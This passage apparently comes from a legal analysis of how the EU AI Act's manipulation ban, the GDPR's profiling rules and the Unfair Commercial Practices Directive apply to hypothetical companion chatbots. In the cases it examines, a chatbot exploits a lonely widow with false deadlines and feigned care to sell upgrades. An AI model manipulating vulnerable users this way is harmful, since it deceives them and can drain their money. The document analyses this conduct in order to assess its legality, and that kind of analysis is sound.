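Article 5(1)(a) may also apply. The deadline and the fear are made up, so the technique is deceptive, and the timing suggests that it was chosen to impair her judgment. Significant harm is harder to show. One payment of €60 probably isn't enough, but a year of payments from a small pension might be, as might a growing dependence that cuts her off from other people. Loneliness alone may not bring the case under Article 5(1)(b), because the Commission's guidelines treat it as something anyone can experience and not, by itself, as a specific social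 or economic situation. The guidelines do leave room for point (a) to cover loneliness. Point (b) could still apply if the system exploited a vulnerability due to her age.

In a version of this case without a profile, memory is off and the company has stored nothing about her, but she types that nobody has called all week. The model replies that it will always be there for her, if she upgrades before midnight. It has inferred her loneliness from one sentence and used it to sell to her. Her message is still personal data if the company can link it to her account, and using it to judge her state of mind for a sale is arguably still profiling. Without a stored profile, the company's conduct is harder to prove, but it is not clearly lawful under the GDPR. The analysis under Article 5 hardly changes, because the lie, the pressure and the harm are the same.

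A third company might send every user the same message at eleven o'clock, with the same false deadline, without using anyone's data to decide what to say. The rules on profiling would hardly apply. The false deadline would still be unlawful, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always bans false claims of limited availability made to rush a decision. The message would also reach many more people than a tailored one, so it could do more harm in total even if it worked less well on each person.

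Data protection rules can also apply where rules against manipulation do not. If the first chatbot used its profile of the user to recommend a bereavement group that charges a small fee, described the group accurately and disclosed its commission, it would probably not be manipulating her. But it would still be profiling her, perhaps with health data, and the company would need a legal basis for that.

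Deleting the profile would protect this user from the appeal to her husband's death, unless she mentioned him again. It would not remove the instruction to sell, the false deadline, or the model's general knowledge that lonely people respond to warmth. If the company also trained the model on which conversations ended in a purchase, the model could learn to detect statements like hers, and deleting her profile afterwards would not undo that training.
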